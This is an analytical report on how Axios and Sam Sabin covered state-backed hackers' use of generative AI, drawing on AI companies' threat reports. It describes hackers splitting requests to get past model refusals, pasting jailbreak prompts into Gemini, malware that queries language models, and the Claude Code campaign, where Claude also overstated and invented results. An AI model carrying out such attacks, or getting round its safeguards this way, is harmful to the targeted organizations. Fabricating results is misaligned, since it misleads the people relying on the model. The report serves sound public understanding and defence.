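# Sam Sabin's Axios reporting on state-backed hackers' use of generative AI

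## Who is Sam Sabin, and what kind of evidence does she report on?

Sam Sabin is a cybersecurity reporter at Axios, an American news company, and writes its weekly newsletter Future of Cybersecurity. Part of her beat is how state-backed hackers use generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or code on request. State-backed hackers are groups that work for a government or that investigators link to one. Much of what the public knows about their use of AI comes from the companies that make it. Microsoft and OpenAI published early accounts in February 2024, and since then they, Google and later Anthropic have published threat reports, which describe hostile activity a company has found, who it thinks is responsible and what it did in response.

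Many of the groups in these reports have links to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. They use large language models, the text-trained AI systems behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Some use them to help with hacking, and others use them in influence operations, which are covert efforts to sway public opinion, for example with fake accounts.

### The newsletters and their bylines

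Roush (2022), in *Axios hires Politico's Sabin to cover cybersecurity*, reported that Axios had hired Sam Sabin, who had been writing Politico's cybersecurity newsletter, to write Codebook, a newsletter on the same subject that Axios was about to relaunch. Codebook came out on Tuesdays and Fridays from August 16, 2022. In the first edition, Sabin (2022), in *Codebook*, listed state-backed hacking among the subjects that interested her most, along with ransomware, attacks on critical infrastructure and abuses of data privacy. She also complained that jargon kept outsiders away from cybersecurity news, and invited readers to tell her when she used it.

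*Codebook* ended on February 28, 2025, and the weekly *Future of Cybersecurity* replaced it on March 4. In *Future of Cybersecurity*, Sabin (2025) described her readers as executives defending against hackers, government officials trying to help them, and anyone curious about what hackers are doing. She named AI-driven threats as one focus of her coverage and added a weekly item on a newly uncovered hacking tactic.

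Archived copies of Axios newsletters often carry no byline. Many end with the line "With Sam Sabin", but that line promotes the newsletter and doesn't show who wrote a given edition. It appears at the end of Axios' *Codebook* (2023), the February 17, 2023 edition, which her colleague Peter Allen Clark wrote while she was away. Her editors wrote Axios' *Codebook* (2025), the February 21, 2025 edition, while she was on vacation, and it includes an item on an OpenAI threat report.

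This report therefore credits a story to Sabin only if its byline, its metadata, her newsletter or her author page (Axios' *Sam Sabin*) confirms that she wrote it. For all other stories, it uses "Axios reported". For instance, the newsletter edition of October 13, 2026, has a byline that links to her author page. The archived text of the March 19, 2024, edition, Axios' *Codebook* (2024), has only the footer, so this report credits it to Axios.

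### Where a caveat appears in an Axios story

Axios's house style, Smart Brevity, is based on the assumption that readers are distracted. An item opens with a sentence or two of news and continues in short paragraphs and bullet points, many under a bold label. In *Smart Brevity*, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei (2025) advised writers to distill the most important point into one sentence, use as few words as possible and then stop.

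Axios HQ's *Axioms cut read time and boost comprehension*, a guide from the business that sells software based on the style, defines the labels. "Why it matters" gives readers the context to see how the news affects them. "Yes, but" qualifies a point or introduces a counterpoint. "Reality check" is not on the guide's list, but Sabin uses it in much the same way as "Yes, but". In March 2025 she reported on a test by Mitre, an American research organization, in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek correctly answered more than 90% of questions about offensive hacking. Under "Reality check" she added that the model had taken 31 minutes to complete tasks in the test, far longer than OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that real-time use of such skills remained "super limited".

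Axios HQ's *Understanding Smart Brevity®* says that news and significance always come first, and it puts average reading time at 26 seconds. Axios' *Our secret sauce for better communication* (2022) says more bluntly that most people will not read most of what anyone writes. Many readers will therefore miss a caveat placed low in an item.

In the February 21, 2025 edition, Axios placed an important caveat far down its item on OpenAI. In the second sentence, under "Why it matters", Axios told readers that AI's potential to supercharge disinformation and speed up state-backed cyberattacks was moving from theory to reality. About 400 words later, under "Yes, but", it added that attackers can run open-source models on their own machines, which makes their work harder to detect. At the newsletter's own estimated reading speed of about 260 words a minute, someone who stopped after 26 seconds would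 have read about 115 words and been partway through the account of the first Chinese campaign.

The 26-second figure comes from a company with software to sell and does not describe Sabin's readers specifically, so the calculation is only an illustration. The position of the "Yes, but" also varies. In her March 2025 lead story on a pause in American cyber operations against Russia, it came before the halfway point. Bold type also helps a skimming reader find a caveat that a conventional newspaper story might leave until its fifteenth paragraph. Still, the limits of a finding tend to come after the finding. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reported that about 77,000 internet-facing installations of n8n, an automation tool, ran versions affected by a critical flaw. Only its second-to-last paragraph warned that the data did not establish whether attackers could exploit them.

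### How an AI company writes a threat report

Unlike outside investigators, an AI company has a record of what users typed into its model and the answers they got. To turn that record into a threat report, the company has to connect accounts to a group, work out what the users were trying to do, block their access and decide what to publish.

The first of these tasks is attribution, the judgment that a particular group or government is behind an activity. The clues vary in strength. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that overlapped with groups already known to the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. At least one email address was reportedly used both to register a ChatGPT account and to send phishing messages, which are meant to trick people into giving up passwords or access. The users' targets included Taiwan's semiconductor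 industry and American think tanks, and some of their code resembled malware that the two firms had described.

OpenAI had less evidence about a cluster of Korean-language accounts in the same report. Their language, active hours and overlap with research by the security firm Trellix were all consistent with North Korean hackers, but the company said it could not independently attribute the accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one set of users who wrote in Simplified Chinese, hid their location with VPNs and used terms typical of China's public security system. The company judged that they likely came from China but could not establish which institution they belonged to.

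The requests are hard to interpret because many of them are ordinary. A spy might ask a chatbot to translate a letter, fix some code or build a website, just as a student would. OpenAI calls this a "gray zone" and says it looks for patterns of behavior rather than judging single exchanges. After ChatGPT refused one Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious code, the developer asked for harmless-looking components instead and probably assembled them elsewhere.

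The company then bans the accounts and may pass technical details to others. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) set out a policy of disabling accounts or cutting off services when the company caught a group it was tracking, and of notifying other AI providers when it saw such a group using their tools.

Publication is the last step, and it is selective. OpenAI counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025, and it presents its findings as case studies. Readers do not learn how many suspicious accounts the company left out or missed. A growing number of cases could mean more misuse, better detection or more reporting, and readers cannot tell which from the published cases.

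### What was asked, and what happened next

This evidence is useful for showing what a user wanted from one company's model and what the model returned. Sometimes it can also link separate activities. In the February 2025 case, the same operation had generated comments attacking a Chinese dissident on X and Spanish-language articles that ran on Latin American news sites. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that the company could not have connected the two without seeing how the group used AI.

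OpenAI cannot see what users do with an answer after they copy it out of ChatGPT. It said it could not independently verify what the Russian-speaking developer did outside ChatGPT. It found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs in the campaigns Trellix described. The Chinese-language users had also looked into automating more of their work with DeepSeek, but OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model.

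A case Sabin covered on February 25, 2026 shows how an AI company may see only part of an operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model, as part of a larger effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local machines. If the user had edited those reports elsewhere, OpenAI would have had little more than a record of the refused request.

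Results are easier to judge for influence operations than for hacking, because the posts are public. In June 2026 OpenAI checked what its banned users had posted and found that most of it drew little or no engagement. It put the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads, because the posts had stayed on one platform and had not broken out. A hack leaves its traces on the victim's network, which an AI company normally can't see.

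Google has access to broader evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on both Gemini activity and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which investigates break-ins. Sabin similarly broadens her evidence by interviewing people who respond to attacks. For *AM Deep Dive* (2025), her overview of the four countries, she spoke to Sam Rubin of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, who described Iranian-linked hackers using generative AI to make malicious PDFs for phishing emails. His account is evidence from the attacks themselves, but it comes from a company that sells protection against them.

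The AI companies also have their own interests. When OpenAI concludes that its models gave hackers no new abilities, it is judging its own product, and only the company has the chat logs needed to check that conclusion. The later dispute over Anthropic's report on an automated spying campaign involves the same problem. The companies' findings may still be right. A reporter can question their investigators and ask outside experts whether the account is plausible, but usually cannot examine the underlying records.

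### Productivity gain, automation and novel capability

"AI-powered" can describe both a hacker who used a chatbot to correct an email and one whose software ran most of an attack. Three terms help distinguish such cases, and an invented example shows how they differ. A choir in Wales wants to invite Finnish choirs to a festival. Two of its members know some Finnish and can write five letters a week with a dictionary.

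A **productivity gain** means doing a task the group could already do, but faster, more cheaply or in more languages. The choir could already write to Finland. Now the two members ask a chatbot for drafts, correct them and send fifty letters a week, which may also read better.

**Automation** means giving AI a series of known tasks, with people making only some of the decisions. The choir now sets up an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools to carry out many steps by itself. The agent finds the addresses, writes and sends the letters, sorts the replies and drafts the follow-ups. The members approve the guest list and handle the occasional awkward question. They used to do every step themselves, but now their free evenings no longer limit how many choirs they can invite.

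A **novel capability** is something the group could not have done without AI. For example, if nobody in the choir can hold a conversation in Finnish and no interpreter is available, live voice translation lets the members phone Finnish conductors and discuss the program. If they could have afforded an interpreter from the next town, the AI has only saved them money, which is a productivity gain.

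So the label depends on what the group could do beforehand, which outsiders seldom know. OpenAI instead asks whether its models gave hackers anything they could not have obtained from public sources. By that test, a beginner who becomes competent with a chatbot's help has gained nothing new, even though access to public sources does not by itself make anyone competent. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, concludes that attackers use language models to speed up their work and only rarely for novel attacks. It also quotes Anthropic's warning about beginners, that the models "flatten the learning curve for malicious actors".

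In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) announced that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were deploying "novel AI-enabled malware" that changes its behavior while it runs. "Novel" here describes the software's design and doesn't imply that the malware let its users do something they couldn't do before.

The three categories also don't rank attacks by the damage they do. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a run of attacks by AI agents, in a passage quoted by its chief technology officer in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026). None of the weaknesses was new, and the agents' tools offered nothing that a typical attacker lacked, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. This automation involved no novel capability, yet it knocked services offline and gave attackers a foothold in some organizations' systems.

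## What did the early reports say hackers were doing with chatbots?

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google repeatedly found state-backed hackers using chatbots for fairly ordinary tasks, such as looking things up, translating, fixing code and drafting messages. The companies concluded that AI was making the groups faster without giving them new abilities. Axios included some version of that conclusion in most of its stories, but the wording and prominence varied, and it gave one major study only a single line.

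### Five hacking groups in February 2024

On February 14, 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published linked accounts of five state-backed groups that had used large language models. Microsoft was then tracking more than 300 hacking groups, about half of them state-backed. It gave OpenAI details of online infrastructure it already associated with hackers, and OpenAI looked for matching users of its own services. This method misses groups that weren't already known, and Microsoft described the five as a sample, so the number doesn't show how many groups were using AI. The table combines Microsoft's account with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

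| Group | Linked to | Main uses of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard (Fancy Bear) | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet (Kimsuky) | North Korea | Finding defense experts and think tanks; drafting spear-phishing emails, which are aimed at chosen people; understanding known software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm (Imperial Kitten) | Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Phishing emails; code for apps and websites; ways to disable antivirus software |
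| Charcoal Typhoon (Aquatic Panda) | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts and debugging; phishing content |
| Salmon Typhoon (Maverick Panda) | China | Translating technical papers; looking up intelligence agencies and prominent people; fixing code |

Many of the requests fit the groups' usual work. Emerald Sleet was already posing as universities and nonprofits to draw out experts on North Korea, and it used a model to find such experts and draft emails probably meant for them. Crimson Sandstorm generated one phishing email made to look as if it came from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built. Salmon Typhoon used models much like a search engine. When it asked for help with code that looked malicious, the model refused.

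Microsoft concluded that the groups were treating AI as "another productivity tool". Microsoft and OpenAI had seen no particularly novel attack techniques and no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely. OpenAI had earlier tested GPT-4 with outside security experts and found that it offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for hacking beyond what public tools without AI could already do. The company said the five groups' activity was consistent with those tests, but it published no measurement of how much time or effort the groups had saved.

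Axios' *Nation-state hackers are already using AI chatbots*, published the same day, said that officials had long warned of faster attacks and that "now that reality is here". It listed the Russian, North Korean and Iranian groups separately and the two Chinese groups together. It added that the companies had seen no AI-enabled cyberattacks, meaning attacks that someone programs a model to carry out by itself.

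Axios's account was narrower than what the companies had said. Microsoft had also seen no new techniques in attacks run by people. Axios did explain that many of the examples matched experts' predictions that AI would "simply speed up" hackers' work, but it did not say that OpenAI considered the gain small.

### Influence operations in the 2024 election year

OpenAI's next report, on May 30, 2024, dealt with propaganda. It covered five influence operations that the company had disrupted over three months, according to The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says*. Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) described all five:

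- Spamouflage, a Chinese network, debugged code and wrote posts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean.
- Doppelganger, a Russian operation, translated articles and turned news stories into Facebook posts.
- Bad Grammar, a Russian campaign that OpenAI had not known about before, wrote short political comments for Telegram and debugged a program that ran an automated account there.
- The International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian operation, wrote and translated long articles and headlines.
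- STOIC, an Israeli company, produced articles and comments for covert campaigns around the world.

This time Axios opened with the main limit, reporting that OpenAI had "yet to see novel attacks enabled through its tools". Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said every operation mixed AI output with older material, such as text written by hand and memes copied from the internet. AI helped the operators write faster and with fewer mistakes. Their hardest task was still getting posts to spread into the mainstream, and OpenAI rated all five operations low in severity because none showed signs of achieving this.

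Axios also cautioned that the evidence might be incomplete, because operators could be using other companies' models, especially open-source ones that are harder for outsiders to monitor. "What you have is what we've got so far," Nimmo said.

On August 16, Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024) reported that OpenAI had, for the first time, removed an operation focused on the American elections. OpenAI linked it to Storm-2035, an Iranian group that Microsoft had described a week earlier. The operators ran five websites that posed as progressive or conservative news outlets, and used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments. Topics included the presidential race, the Israel-Hamas war and Israel's presence at the Olympics. OpenAI found a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram spreading the material. Meta told Axios that the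 Instagram account had ties to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland.

Most of the accounts drew little engagement, which Axios reported under "Reality check". It also quoted Nimmo's advice to "stay alert, but stay calm" and his point that posting online is very different from reaching an audience. Three organizations had each seen a different part of this operation, so the link to Iran is more secure than it would be from chat logs alone.

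OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) said the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year by October. The AI-related campaign that had spread furthest on social media was a hoax. A post appeared to expose Russian trolls who had forgotten to pay for OpenAI's model, but Nimmo said the company's models had not generated the post. Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024) led with the hoax and said the effect of foreign AI use on that year's election appeared modest.

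OpenAI had also reported, in *SweetSpecter* (2024), that a suspected Chinese group had researched software flaws and written code with ChatGPT while sending phishing messages to OpenAI's own employees. SC Media reported that another group, CyberAv3ngers, had looked up default passwords for industrial control devices. SC Media also quoted OpenAI's conclusion that it had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in hackers' ability to create substantially new malware or build viral audiences. Axios mentioned the attempt on employees' email accounts but not how the hackers had used ChatGPT. It quoted Nimmo on audiences but did not report the conclusion about malware.

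### Google's study of Gemini

OpenAI's reports were collections of cases. Google's threat researchers took a broader approach. They started with the state-backed groups they already tracked and examined what those groups had typed into the Gemini web app. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the work took place during 2024. Google published the results on January 29, 2025.

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) found that hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. They included more than 20 groups linked to China, more than 10 to Iran, nine to North Korea and three to Russia. China had the most groups, but Iranian hackers used Gemini most heavily, and one group, APT42, accounted for more than 30% of their use. Google did not publish Iran's share of all hacking-related use, but it attributed three quarters of the prompts for influence operations to Iranian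 groups.

APT42 used Gemini to research defense experts and organizations and to write phishing material, including text tailored to an American defense organization. Chinese hackers' requests resembled those of an IT administrator. One group asked how to install an Outlook plug-in silently on every computer in a network, which a company's own staff do routinely but which is also useful to an intruder.

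North Korean groups used a chatbot to draft cover letters and to ask about salaries and jobs on LinkedIn. Google judged that this probably supported a scheme in which North Koreans take remote jobs at Western companies under false identities and send their wages to the regime. Some of their other research was about organizations that the same group had already tried to hack in campaigns Google had stopped, so Google could connect those chatbot questions to actual attacks.

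Russian hackers used Gemini very little, and most of what they did with it looked harmless. Google suggested that they may have avoided Western services that could monitor them, used Russian models, run models on their own machines or preferred another Western chatbot. Their light use of Gemini is therefore weak evidence that they used little AI overall.

Google also found a handful of low-effort attempts to get around Gemini's safety rules, in which hackers pasted in "jailbreak" prompts that others had published online. One group tried this to get code for a tool that knocks websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The group gave up after Gemini refused.

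Google concluded that the hackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". It said that AI was useful to skilled hackers in much the same way as Metasploit, a widely used hacking toolkit, and that less skilled hackers could use AI to learn and to build tools more quickly. In influence operations, the pro-China network Dragonbridge had used AI-generated news presenters in YouTube videos since 2022 without attracting significantly more engagement from real viewers.

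Axios does not appear to have run a full story on the study. Its January 31, 2025 newsletter, archived as Axios' *Catch up quick* (2025), had one line, credited to The Wall Street Journal, saying that Chinese and Iranian hackers were using Gemini and other models to "bolster their cyberattacks". The line did not mention that Google had found no novel capabilities. Fortune put that finding in its headline, *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks—yet* (Lazzaro, 2025).

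### Chinese operations in early 2025

Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), published on February 21, covered two sets of ChatGPT accounts. The people behind one set were helping to build and sell a tool for monitoring social media. They claimed the tool sent Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). They asked ChatGPT for sales pitches and debugging help, but the tool ran on other companies' models, as OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) explains.

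The other set had produced the Spanish-language articles that ran on Latin American news sites. OpenAI said it had never before seen a Chinese group plant long articles in mainstream media to turn Latin American readers against the United States. Getting established publishers to carry the articles was more than most of the 2024 campaigns had achieved, but it doesn't show how many people read them or changed their minds.

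OpenAI's June 2025 report described ten cases, four of them probably from China. Axios does not seem to have covered the report, although it contained some of the most detailed evidence so far on how an influence operation works. In a campaign OpenAI called "Sneer Review", people used ChatGPT to write posts for TikTok and X, and replies to them, to make the posts seem popular. They generated 220 comments for a video smearing a Pakistani activist, Mahrang Baloch. The video showed 199 comments, so they probably wrote most of them. Two of the campaign's TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, but OpenAI warned against trusting any of the engagement figures.

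The same users had ChatGPT write what looked like a staff performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. Their social media activity closely matched the steps in the review. In a second Chinese case, users posed as journalists and analysts and translated messages that looked like attempts to manipulate people in the United States and Europe. Their marketing material advertised fake social media campaigns and efforts to recruit intelligence sources, Michigan Public reported.

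OpenAI also found suspected North Korean job applicants using ChatGPT to automate their résumés, answer interview questions, and write software that moves a computer's mouse so that an absent worker appears to be at the keyboard. Storm-2035, the Iranian operation from the previous summer, had also returned despite OpenAI's ban.

### Several models at once

OpenAI's report of October 7, 2025 repeated that hackers were building AI into their existing work. The Chinese-language phishing group, for example, mainly wanted to reduce language errors in its emails and fix its code faster. OpenAI described the group as technically competent but unsophisticated. Its members discussed details of encryption but then used a fixed key, and they left implausible contact details in the signatures of their phishing emails.

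The newer finding was that some users combined models from different companies. This was the main point of Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, which gave three examples. A Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for a video generator. The Chinese-language group researched how to automate phishing with DeepSeek. An operator that OpenAI had banned the year before later appeared in an Anthropic threat report.

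Axios wrote that the adversaries "typically" planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out their schemes. OpenAI was more cautious and could not confirm which company's software had made the Russian videos, or whether the Chinese-language group had automated anything. Three examples from a longer set of cases also don't show what was typical.

Axios reported Nimmo's view that hackers were mostly using ChatGPT to improve old tactics rather than invent new ones. He added that when hackers spread their work over several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of it. OpenAI can therefore say that ChatGPT gave a group no new abilities, but not that the group gained none from other models or from combining them.

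The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls "Stop News", is an example of such a combination. Its operators gave ChatGPT a long Russian text and asked for a video script. They cut the script into two-sentence pieces, asked for a video prompt for each piece and had the whole script translated into French. The finished videos praised Russia's role in Africa, and some had an AI-generated newsreader.

The main X account of the Stop News operation had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them more widely. In 2024, OpenAI had rated Stop News Category Three on the Breakout Scale, partly because British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its content. The French government agency Viginum and other researchers later showed that these partnerships were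 probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to place articles on the sites without permission. OpenAI has since lowered the rating to Category Two, which means activity on several platforms without much spread to real communities.

A Chinese-origin operation in the same report was also rated Category Two. It posted about the South China Sea, the Philippine president and Hong Kong's democracy activists, and often the only replies came from its own accounts. One operator criticized Hong Kong activists from one account and defended them from another.

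Axios ended its story by saying the campaigns "didn't seem to be very effective, per the report". This is a fair summary of the influence operations, but it is less well supported for the hacking cases, because OpenAI could not see their results.

### Sabin's comparison of four countries

In *Axios AM Deep Dive* on October 25, 2025, Sabin (2025) compared how China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were using AI. She noted that all four countries were good at hacking before generative AI. She also reported Microsoft's warning about AI copies of trusted news anchors, cloned voices and attempts to plant misleading information in the data companies use to train models.

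Sabin's accounts of China and Russia came from Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence team. Joyce said Chinese hackers use AI "as a side saddle" or "a buddy" to improve influence operations and other schemes. Her description fits the earlier reports, but Google and OpenAI had already published much more detail about Chinese hackers' coding, phishing and research into targets.

Joyce also said Russian hackers were experimenting with AI-powered malware in attacks on Ukrainian organizations, which the chatbot studies had not shown. Google described one such program, PromptSteal, the following month. Nine months earlier, Google had found that Russian hackers used Gemini less than hackers from the other three countries did. Both findings can be true, because malware leaves evidence on victims' systems even if its makers don't use Gemini.

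Sabin wrote that North Koreans use live deepfake video in job interviews and make false IDs and résumés with chatbots. She attributed the whole comparison to people who respond to attacks, but named no individual source for North Korea. The claim about résumés matches OpenAI's findings from June. OpenAI had also seen suspected North Korean applicants researching software that can feed outside video into a live call, which makes the deepfake claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

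The account of Iran came from Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks, who described the malicious PDFs in phishing emails. It is consistent with what Google had seen APT42 doing. Sabin's entry on China mentioned influence operations but her entry on Iran did not, so a reader might think AI propaganda was mainly a Chinese activity. Google's January figures had shown Iran using Gemini for that purpose far more than China.

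## When did the coverage turn from assistance to automated attacks?

The coverage shifted in November 2025. On November 5, Google described malware that queries a language model while it runs, and on November 13, Anthropic reported that suspected Chinese state hackers had automated most of a spying campaign with its coding tool. Axios covered both. Since the first reports in February 2024, its stories had mostly been about hackers asking chatbots for help. In the year after November 2025, more of them were about AI agents doing the work while people chose the targets.

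### Malware that asks a model for instructions

Google Threat Intelligence Group had found malware that gets some of its instructions from a language model while running, whereas most malware carries all its instructions with it. Google listed five pieces of malware with AI features, three of which it had seen in real operations. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* focused on two of the five, PromptFlux and PromptSteal.

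PromptFlux was a prototype. Its developer meant it to get new versions of its own code from Gemini so that antivirus software wouldn't recognize it, but had left the self-updating function switched off. Google said the program could not yet compromise a victim's device or network, and did not attribute it to any group. The file names suggested it came from criminals seeking money rather than from a government.

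Google said APT28, the Russian military hackers whom Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, had already used malware called PromptSteal against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator while it queried an open-source language model for commands to collect documents and details about the infected computer. It then ran the commands and sent the results to the hackers. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

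Axios reported that PromptFlux was still in development and, under "Reality check", called both programs "pretty nascent". Earlier in the article, however, it described both as changing their behavior "mid-attack", although Google had no sign that PromptFlux had attacked anyone. Axios also wrote that PromptSteal "lets hackers interact with it using prompts". According to Google, the program sends the model requests that its creators wrote in advance, and the victim, not the hacker, types prompts, expecting a picture.

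Neither program automates much. APT28 could have written the same commands into PromptSteal beforehand, as malware authors normally do, so the model gave the group no new ability to steal files. PromptFlux would automate disguising its code, but self-altering malware has existed since the 1990s.

Axios left out a case in Google's report that comes closer to a novel capability. An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, had relied on publicly available hacking tools and was now using Gemini for research as it developed its own. Google called this "an evolution in the group's capability". But the hackers pasted into Gemini a script that contained the address of their control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt their campaign. Nobody outside the group knows whether it could have made the switch without AI, so it is safer to call this a productivity gain than a novel capability.

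Billy Leonard of Google's threat team told Axios that PromptSteal's use of an open-source model worried him. Google can add safeguards to Gemini, but hackers who download a model may be able to weaken its built-in safeguards. He also said the findings were no reason to panic.

### The Claude Code campaign

Sabin reported Anthropic's finding the day the company published it. Claude Code is an AI programming agent that can run software as well as write it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September, spent ten days mapping it and banned accounts as it found them. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It called the hackers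 a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not publish its reasons.

The hackers had built a system that divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Automate Cyber-Attacks With AI-Powered Claude Code* put the number of critical human decisions at four to six per campaign.

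Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations a second, but it did not publish the calculation. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. If the shorter human times went with the shorter Claude times, and the longer with the longer, people accounted for only about 3 to 5% of the time in these examples, well below the 10 to 20% implied by Anthropic's estimate. The overall estimate must include other human work or measure effort by something other than time.

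Two findings in the same report make the campaign less remarkable. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its output. The hackers also relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and Anthropic wrote that their own development work "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities".

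By Anthropic's own account, this was automation, and on a much larger scale than PromptSteal. Experienced hackers could already do each step, but now a few people could work on more targets at once. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*, published three days after Sabin's story, credited Anthropic with finding the first documented "fully automated cyberattack", though Anthropic had written "largely executed without human intervention". The article gave the 80 to 90% figure further down.

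### Doubts about the evidence

Security researchers soon questioned the finding, and Axios reported their objections on November 18 in *Fortune 500 scrambles after Anthropic's warning of automated cyberattacks*. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, had told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get things out of these models "that nobody else can". Other researchers pointed out that Anthropic had left out details common in threat reports. It published no examples of the hackers' prompts and no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations check whether the same hackers have been in their networks.

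Pukar Hamal, chief executive of SecurityPal, a company that vets the security of other firms' suppliers, replied that many threat reports omit such information because fear of lawsuits has made security firms more cautious about what they share. But executives on his company's security council had complained to him about the same lack of detail, and his customers had been flooding SecurityPal with questions about their own AI tools since Anthropic's report came out.

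His answer gives a reason for the omission but not the missing evidence. Without the technical traces, outside investigators could not look for the campaign on victims' networks and had to take the automation estimate on trust.

Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, objected that the hackers weren't inventing anything new, but Anthropic had said much the same about their tools. The main dispute was over how much Claude had done without help. Some researchers said that in their experience AI agents could not yet carry out long series of tasks without people, and that they automated attacks little better than much older hacking tools did.

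### A zero-day, water systems and a power plant

In May 2026, Google reported what may have been the first known case of criminals using AI to find a zero-day and turn it into a working attack. According to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*, several criminal groups worked together to find a flaw that would let them bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system. The attempt failed, and Google told the software's maker about the flaw. Google did not name the groups or the software. It also did not link the attempt to a government, so the case is relevant here only as a sign of what state-backed hackers might also do.

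Google inferred the use of AI from the attackers' code, which had too many explanatory comments, a made-up severity rating for the flaw and a style typical of AI-written Python. These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for help with the programming. Google thought a model had probably done both.

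On the public evidence, using AI to find a new flaw is a productivity gain. Hackers were finding zero-days long before they had language models, and Google did not establish that these groups would have failed without one. It would be a novel capability if the groups turned out to lack the skill to find the flaw themselves. The state-backed example in the same story is easier to classify. APT45, a North Korean military group, was automating a tedious job by using AI to test thousands of exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws.

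In June, Anthropic published a count that supports the view that AI was changing the pace of attacks more than their methods. The company compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and every one fitted an existing category. However, the categories are broad, so a cleverer phishing email still counts as phishing. Anthropic also pointed out that the catalogue has no entry for using an AI agent to run a whole attack, which it considers typical of the most dangerous users.

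On August 25 Axios turned to attacks on public utilities with *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, which combined two sets of events with very different evidence of AI use. American officials had warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had played a key role in attacks on U.S. water systems. In Britain, The Telegraph had reported that Iran-backed hackers broke into a power plant, which shut down for four days. The Axios story gives no evidence that AI was used in the British attack. It connected the two through one expert, Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks, who had "medium confidence" that the same hackers were responsible for both.

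AI's role in the water attacks was a productivity gain because it shortened the attackers' preparation. Suspected Iranian hackers had studied such equipment for years, and Mueller said attackers might previously have had to obtain a device or work through its manuals before they could target it. Axios likewise wrote that AI "isn't fundamentally changing" how hackers break in. The damage so far was limited. In some towns, water pressure changed and officials advised people to boil their water. The British attack doesn't belong in any of the three categories because there is no evidence that the attackers used AI.

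### What Sabin covered in September

Google and Anthropic both published threat reports in the second week of September. Townsend (2026) wrote in SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that Google saw criminals and state-backed hackers increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks. Sabin's September 10 story covered Anthropic's report and did not mention Google's.

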